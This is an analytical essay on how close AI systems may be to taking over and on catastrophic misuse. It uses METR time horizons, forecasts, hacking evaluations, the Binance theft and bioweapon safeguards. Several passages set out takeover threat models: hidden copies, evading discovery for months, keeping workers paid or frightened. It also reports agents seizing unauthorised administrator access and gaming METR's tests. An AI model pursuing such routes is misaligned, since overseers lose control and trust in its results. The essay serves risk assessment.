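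Existing models are a long way from that, but Bostrom thought a large gap in ability need not take long to close. He argued that the difference between a dull person and Einstein is small compared with the full range of possible minds, so a system good at improving AI might cross it quickly.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* sets a much lower bar. Holden Karnofsky, who directed AI strategy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

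Suppose training a model takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ calculations a year, and the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies could earn money, pay or trick people into helping, and set up their own sites where nobody could easily switch them off. Karnofsky writes that we would have "a civilization-level problem" if the copies had human-like skills and wanted to disempower people.

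Nobody could afford to run 300 million agents today. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project wrote about $6.5 million worth of tokens in 88 hours at public prices, or $650 per agent. At that rate, 300 million agents would cost about $19 trillion a year. A million would cost about $65 billion a year, which is less than the largest technology companies already spend on data centres. Agents that had hijacked a company's computers wouldn't have to pay for computing, but they would still need enough chips to run on.

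Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If a model is bad at hiding, a million copies of it will be too, whereas a million people will include a few superb strategists and con artists.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a takeover would require a fixed level of capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A mediocre system that controls an electricity grid has more power than a brilliant one with no access to anything. They expect people to hand over power slowly in risky fields, perhaps over decades, because a system must work well in small jobs before people trust it with large ones. A system that lacked common sense would fail early, when it could do little harm. They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at persuading others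 to act against their own interests.

The break-ins of 2026 count against part of this argument. The July agents gained administrator access to Hugging Face's systems without being given it. AI companies also gave agents an employee's permissions while the monitoring software still had serious flaws. The argument is stronger for armies, grids and factories, where an intruder can do a lot of damage by hacking but needs people to keep things running. If the argument is right, the danger can grow as organisations connect existing models to more equipment, even if the models don't improve.

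Bostrom's bar is probably higher than necessary. Small groups of people with ordinary human abilities have seized countries, although they had soldiers who obeyed them and needed to control only one country. Karnofsky's bar is also easier to use, because researchers can compare a model with a skilled person but have no superintelligence to compare it with.

### Why the skills have to combine

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more specific list in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The systems that worry him outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that shows what they would gain from having power over people. The list overlaps with Baum's seven characteristics, but Carlsmith does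 not require a system to excel at every skill that brings power.

A takeover plan would need several skills to work together. Suppose a plan needs a successful break-in (95% likely), months without discovery (20%), enough money (80%) and help from a few key people (50%). If these made-up chances are independent, the plan works 7.6% of the time. Making the break-in certain would raise that only to 8%, while raising the chance of staying hidden from 20% to 60% would triple it, to about 23%. The fastest progress so far has been in hacking, so a takeover may be further off than one would guess from the hacking results alone. But one skill can sometimes replace another. For example, an AI that is good at hacking could steal money it couldn't earn.

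A system also needs chips, electricity and factories. Chips fail or become outdated, and replacements come from a few plants that rely on specialised machines, very pure chemicals and experienced staff. People run the power stations and repair the grid. A system that killed those people before it had robots to replace them would soon shut down.

An AI system could instead keep the human workers it depends on, which would take less technical ability but more skill at managing people. It would have to keep millions of them paid, frightened or unaware for years, including some who could cut its power. This would be easiest if companies and governments had already built their operations around the system, as they have by the end of Cotra's chain of events.

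### Reliability over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 13% of the time if any mistake makes it fail (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task. If it repairs 90% of them before they do damage, only 0.2% of steps end in failure, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 82%.

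| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | Almost zero |
| Half | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 82% | 14% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

A plan ten times as long has the same chance of success only if fatal mistakes are about a tenth as frequent at each step. A modest improvement in self-correction can therefore turn a plan that almost always fails into one that usually works.

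Mistakes are harder to repair when an agent has opponents. It can rerun a program that crashed, but it can't undo an alert that a security team has already seen. The July agents got away with many blunders because nobody at OpenAI was investigating and a failed attempt usually did little to set them back. In a secret campaign lasting months, a larger share of mistakes would end the campaign.

Benchmark scores can make a model look more dependable than it is. A model that gives the right answer 97% of the time will be right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), if its mistakes are independent. A benchmark that counts a task as solved when one of several attempts succeeds is even more misleading, because it measures the model's best performance rather than what it can do every time.

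A model's best performance matters most when one success is enough, for example when an attacker can keep looking for a single security flaw. A long covert campaign depends more on the model's worst performance.

### How METR measures task length

Time horizons give a rough measure of how far current models are from being capable of a takeover. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, so longer tasks should reveal weaknesses that short ones miss.

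For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, p is one half.

The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that at the time of its spring survey, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and the longest 50% horizon was around 12 hours. If agents failed only through random slips at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would have been nearly 4 hours. The lower figure suggests that agents regularly fail at some fairly short tasks.

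METR saw this pattern in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts won't help with a task that an agent always fails. A long plan that includes such a task will fail too, unless the agent finds a way around it.

The latest estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from the bottom of that range to the top takes more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates. METR has since added much longer tasks. In November the leading model's time horizon was about a work week, and Faisal reports that the leading horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

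The estimated pace depends on where the trend line starts. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasters who used the long-run trend have tended to underestimate progress. That January, Cotra guessed that the leading horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours, but it had already reached around 40 hours in the November measurement.

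### From a work week to a work year

Suppose a takeover requires a model that succeeds half the time on projects that would take a person a work year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks could reliably measure, so reaching it from there would take about seven doublings. Seven doublings would take 28 months at a rate of one every four months, or 49 months at one every seven.

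| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Months at one doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (May 2026) | 7.0 | 25 | 28 | 49 |
| 40 hours (November 2026) | 5.6 | 20 | 23 | 40 |

At four months per doubling, both starting points lead to about the autumn of 2028. At seven months, they lead to the first half of 2030.

At the faster of those two rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months and eight in a year. If a model can do a 40-hour task now, models could do a 113-hour task six months from now and a 320-hour task a year from now. That might be enough for the botnet Amodei fears or the hidden deployment in Cotra's first step, which sound more like projects of weeks or months than of years, but it would be well short of 2,000 hours.

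However, the choice of 2,000 hours is arbitrary. Even for automating computer programming, which is much better understood than takeover, forecasters keep changing the threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation.

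If the trend holds, a tenfold mistake about the threshold changes the date by only about 13 months, because a takeover that needed ten work years instead of one would require 3.3 more doublings at four months each. But if no time horizon is sufficient because the missing skill is something the tasks don't measure, the calculation can't produce a date.

A model can also sometimes complete projects longer than its time horizon. If the curve has the slope implied by the spring figures of 12 and 1.5 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon has about a 7% chance of completing a 2,000-hour project. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR used that spring, but a dangerous project might still succeed before models can complete such projects half the time.

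### What could make the distance shorter or longer

METR's measure leaves out most of what a team can do. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work because many agents could do them at once, but an attacker could also run many agents at once. In November, a thousand agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day. The project was far too large for one person to finish in a year, though it was unusually easy to divide. Better tools and larger computing budgets can also bring out more ability without new training.

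Other evidence suggests that the distance is longer than the doublings imply. METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and its human times come from people new to each task. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by somebody who already knows the project. METR also found that the agent had gamed the test in some apparently successful runs on its longer tasks, so it has to check for cheating.

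In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or another 20 months at the four-month doubling rate. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The exact ratios are uncertain because the estimated horizons were inferred from other benchmark scores, not measured directly, but that conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

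Past doublings may not be a good guide to future ones either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, came from this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

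The largest omission from METR's standard tasks is an opponent who fights back, changes passwords or starts an investigation. In the spring, METR found that agents were much weaker at the skills they would need against one.

Models may also improve more slowly at work that lacks quick, clear feedback, because training by trial and error depends on it. Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example. Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's new open-ended tasks. Models would have even fewer chances to practise deceiving investigators for a year, unless a developer built simulations in which other AI systems played the investigators.

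On balance, the doubling calculation is a reasonable guide to long technical projects that a computer can check. For a contested takeover, it probably gives too short a time, assuming the pace of progress stays the same.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace of improvement may not stay the same. Bostrom described it as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system supplies much of that effort itself, each gain adds to the effort available for the next one.

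Small changes in the assumed doubling time can change the forecast a lot. Starting from 40 hours, 5.6 doublings take about 23 months if each takes four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 18 months. If each takes 20% less, they take 14 months, and the horizon mathematically becomes infinite after 20. Real growth can't continue like that for long, but a model might pass several important levels before something slowed it down. Lifland and colleagues report that people disagree strongly about how much to expect the trend to speed up, and that this can lead to vastly different forecasts.

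METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence that something like this has begun. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. Her argument goes like this:

1. A model's overall capability depends on computing power and on better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
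2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it might amount to a tenfold increase in labour.

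Cotra compares this to every researcher at Anthropic getting ten days of work done each day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The steps are sound if AI has doubled the pace of progress, but each one magnifies any error in that estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 rather than 2, which would require far less help from AI. The tenfold and twelvefold figures are close to each other. However, staff may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

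The third step also suggests that acceleration might slow, because computing power for experiments grows only as fast as a company can obtain chips, and ideas get harder to find. Mowshowitz writes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Outsiders therefore have to take this part of the argument largely on trust.

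Faster research would matter most for takeover if it also improved models' judgement and stealth, which METR's estimate does not cover. A company with far more research labour could use some of it to work on those weaknesses, and its customers would highly value good strategic judgement. This is the most plausible way for models to suddenly gain the abilities they lack for a takeover.

### What the forecasts predict

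On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

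The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, published in June, suggests a much later date. Respondents estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
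|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | Same | Median 2047 |

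Some of the difference comes from how the milestones are defined. AI could replace AI researchers while still being unable to do a lawyer's or a teacher's job. But AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would come close to meeting the institute's definition, so wording cannot explain a gap of about two decades.

Timing explains some of it, because the institute's panel answered in April and May, before the summer's break-ins and METR's report on Anthropic. Its short-term forecasts already look a little low. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The 50% horizon measured in November was a work week, so the 80% horizon would be about five hours if it is still about an eighth as long. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in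 2028, but at recent rates it would arrive in 2027.

A different weakness of the November forecast is that its methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used predict a Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about its own work. METR's report was also the biggest single reason for the change. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it now appears to be was less than 4%. They admit they haven't established why the model was wrong.

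Their forecast also depends on "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. After they adjusted their main model to fit METR's estimate, it typically implied that AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September. But METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI designed in November were useful. These results may be compatible, since designing an evaluation isn't the same as improving a model, and Anthropic has stronger models than the public ones METR tested. Still, the staff's judgment is a reason to doubt the earliest dates.

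Others who take the METR report seriously have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against expecting full superintelligence that year. He reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, having previously suspected that rapid self-improvement might not begin in earnest until the 2030s.

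AI could reach any of these milestones without taking over. AI that automates research inside one company might still be under its staff's control and lack both the propensity and the physical means to seize power. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), and a takeover that everyone can see. If people had come to depend on systems they could not remove, they could pass the point of no return well before they noticed.

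Christiano is one of the few people to forecast takeover itself. According to Mowshowitz, he said in November that a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. This timeline is far shorter than the doubling calculation suggests. A takeover that soon would probably require research to keep accelerating and models to become much better at strategy and concealment. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control of its future in 2027, but considers it a realistic possibility.

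## Catastrophes that need no takeover

People who want to cause a catastrophe can supply much of what a language model lacks. To take over, AI systems would have to choose a goal, plan against opponents and find some way to act in the physical world. A terrorist group or a hostile government already has the goal, and it can make its own plans, hire staff and rent buildings. The model only has to help with the parts of the attack that the group or government can't do itself.

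Some weaknesses that make a takeover unlikely are less reassuring when people misuse a model. METR found that the agents of early 2026 had poor strategic judgement and were bad at hiding. A criminal gang with experienced planners doesn't need a model for either. If the gang only lacks someone who can write attack software, a model that does this well may be enough. How much a model helps depends on what the attacker lacks, so the same model might make a novice dangerous but only save a spy agency some time.

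### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more successful people are at a task when they use a model than when they have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Researchers measure it with randomized trials like those used to test drugs. Suppose 200 volunteers with similar training attempt the same difficult task, with 100 randomly assigned to use the internet alone and the other 100 to use the internet and a model. If 10 people in the first group succeed and 25 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5.

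Chance could account for some of that difference. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the model almost certainly helped. With ten people in each group, the interval would be more than three times as wide and include zero.

How much a factor of 2.5 matters also depends on the initial chance of success, which it could raise from 10% to 25% or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. And researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they must choose a safer task and judge how well it stands in for the real one.

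Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) applies the idea of uplift to real misuse, where it means how much more harm somebody caused with AI than they would have without it. To estimate this, the company looks at the speed, scale and depth of an attack. These estimates are much less certain than a trial's results, because nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

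Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them find and repair flaws in important software.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

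A later version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial plant, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The industrial plant result matters more for catastrophic risk because electricity and water supplies depend on industrial control systems.

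AISI warned in April that its simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the better-protected Zero Energy network, which partly closed the gap between the simulations and real networks.

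Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never allowed. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on an index that combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

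The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of model use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used and heavily checked software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

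So the model's main advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

### Attacks by people using AI

Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026, criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI in real attacks. Anthropic describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Those responsible ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, according to the Orlando radio station WDBO. Anthropic argues that AI helping attackers work faster at every stage, against more targets and with fewer resources, is a larger danger than AI writing exploits, and that people focus too narrowly on the exploits.

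It can be hard to say what AI contributed to an attack, as with the costliest one known to have involved it. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) describes the theft as the biggest crypto heist in history. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denied the accusation.

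Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports the exchange's own account of the attack. In June, an employee who worked on Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance later replaced the employee's computer and changed the passwords. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, met the supposed chief executive online, and downloaded malicious code. On October 20, the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes.

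The theft depended mostly on patience and deception. Con artists were running fake job interviews long before ChatGPT, and the June and September steps didn't require a language model. AI mattered in October, but the tool belonged to the victim. It gave the attackers an opportunity, in the sense used for takeover, because it could reach systems they wanted to control. They might have found another way in without it, though perhaps more slowly or with more risk of discovery. The theft is therefore weak evidence about how much AI improves a hacker's skills, and better evidence that companies create new weak points when they connect AI tools to sensitive systems.

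The hackers then made thousands of seemingly automated transactions to disguise where the money came from. An ordinary program can do that, so the automation alone doesn't show that they used a language model.

None of this amounts to a catastrophe. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and promised to repay its customers. The theft was enormous, but it didn't stop hospitals or power stations from working, and no documented attack by people using AI has come close to doing so.

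That record is only partly reassuring, because thieves need a working financial system to spend what they steal. An attacker who wanted maximum disruption would choose other targets. Amodei believes models like Mythos Preview could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security, and he later warned that agents might seize the whole internet.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, ranks the danger differently. According to Mowshowitz, its August risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats on the grounds that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz finds this odd. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal that the law should require outside tests of powerful models in four areas, including cybersecurity. But there is a good reason to think cyberattacks are less likely than pandemics to kill millions. Engineers can usually restore damaged computers,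 while a pandemic keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped.

### From GPT-4 to the first biological safeguards

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked experts to test whether the model could help people obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours testing it on security questions, mostly using a version without the usual safety training. "I didn’t think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin (2023) in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*.

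The experts concluded that GPT-4 could shorten research by gathering public but hard-to-find information. OpenAI noted that making a weapon takes more than information. Yong-Bee Lim, of the Council on Strategic Risks, agreed that GPT-4 didn't seem to provide the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials. These were expert impressions, since nobody had rigorously compared people using GPT-4 with people using other tools.

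Two years later, the companies were more worried. In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching the level at which they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The following month, Anthropic published trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who didn't.

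Anthropic responded by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called "precautionary and provisional" (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk...*). Bengio and colleagues explain that several other developers added safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices. That is a lower standard of proof than showing that the models did help.

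### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which could be worse than any existing weapon.

According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold and could save even experts a substantial amount of time. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible", partly because of its safeguards.

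Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had not crossed the higher threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The August risk report used a revised definition of the higher threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" such people create new weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The report said that Anthropic's models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The same finding could have meant that they met the old one.

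A reasonable argument for the change is that if a shortage of experts is what prevents people from making new weapons, a test should measure whether a model can replace those experts. But Mowshowitz worries that the change ignores other ways a model could help, and he argues that companies should need a very good reason to relax a rule just as their models are about to break it.

Anthropic applied the new definition to Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded, with "some uncertainty", that the model could help with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts. It gave the model's public counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on sessions in which people tried to get dangerous help and found the model's judgement, ideas and technical guidance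 inadequate. Such sessions can reveal more than a multiple-choice test, but their results depend on how skilled the testers are and how long they keep trying.

### How likely an attack with a new weapon would be

The August report also estimates the danger from new weapons. Mowshowitz quotes its figures for three steps, all of which have to happen.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
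| A particular well-resourced group or state makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19 | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody releases it, on purpose or by accident, within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group or state | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten of them | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The bottom row matches the overall range that Mowshowitz gives for the report, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. He thinks even the top of the range may be too low, partly because states have tried to build such weapons before and laboratories have released dangerous germs by accident.

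Even a small chance of such an attack would matter a great deal. Anthropic expects one to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, though the company considers human extinction from a germ alone implausible. It calculates that a 1% yearly chance of another disaster as bad as Covid-19 would mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2% yearly chance of a disaster ten times worse would mean twice as much.

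Anthropic rated the overall risk from biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty about new ones. That rating assumes that its safeguards usually work, but the report revealed a large failure. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that read conversations and block dangerous ones, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Many of the firms that hired these people had no screening that could keep out a would-be attacker.

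Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search those conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the failure probably did no harm. But finding it led Anthropic to expect an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In a separate incident, a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

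### Skill, materials and defenders

The best argument against alarm is that an attacker who knows how to make a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, and has to do delicate laboratory work without getting caught. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, told Gaulkin that he wasn't sure research was the biggest obstacle. A model can't do the laboratory work itself, and the uplift trials provide much more evidence about planning than about practical skill.

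GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly says that models have improved markedly on tests of biological knowledge, but that it remains unclear what this means for the actual risk to society. The August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift factor of 1.42, much smaller than in Anthropic's trial. Mowshowitz isn't very worried by an uplift of that size. He is mainly concerned that AI will let people do things they previously could not have done at all.

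A model could help someone carry out a biological attack without making any scientific discovery itself. Specialised software for biological research is improving quickly, but RAND notes that people generally need expertise to use it, which prevents many attackers from doing so. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, warns that AI agents could substantially lower this barrier by helping users choose and operate the software and understand its results. Attackers would still need materials and practical skill, so the main effect would be that more people could do part of the work.

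A few people seem to want such help. WDBO reports that Anthropic found users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. One request was for help making a virus more harmful. These attempts weaken the argument that nobody would try, though they don't show that the users could have succeeded.

Defenders can use the same models, and in cybersecurity they have had a head start. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, claimed leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix.

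Biological defence is slower than software defence. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. Amodei hopes that AI will speed up medical research, but a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Governments can approve treatments much faster in an emergency, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines, but they would still have to manufacture and distribute them while the disease was spreading.

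### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards matter much less if an attacker can get a similar model without them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor or ban users, and users can often train away the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Burden said "all bets are off" if a version of GPT-4 without safety training becomes public.

Open models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind in hacking. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so their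 figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

If open models lag by six to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. AISI cautions that past gaps don't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump of spring 2026. But GLM-5.3 could already be used to do harm. Epoch AI found that it could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

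The lag is less certain in biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology, and that it refused none of the dangerous tasks it was given. If that is right, GLM-5.2 is probably more capable in biology than Claude Opus 4 was in May 2025, when Anthropic thought that model's abilities required stronger safeguards. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which has no enforceable safeguards.

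### Whether current models pose a catastrophic threat

Leading closed models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks when their safeguards are working. They can help criminals steal and spy, and the filters fail to block some of that help. Without safeguards, the best models of late 2026 could do far more damage, since they can break into well-protected networks without human help. A determined state could plausibly use them to cut off electricity or other essential services for a time. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to disable many different systems at once and keep them down while engineers worked to restore them, and nobody has shown that AI makes this possible.

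The risk of biological weapons from closed models is low as long as their safeguards are switched on. Without safeguards, the strongest models pose a catastrophic threat. An attack would still be unlikely in any given year, because few people want to carry one out and fewer have the materials and skill. But Anthropic's assessments indicate that its models could help novices with known weapons and well-resourced groups with new ones, and a single successful attack could kill millions of people.
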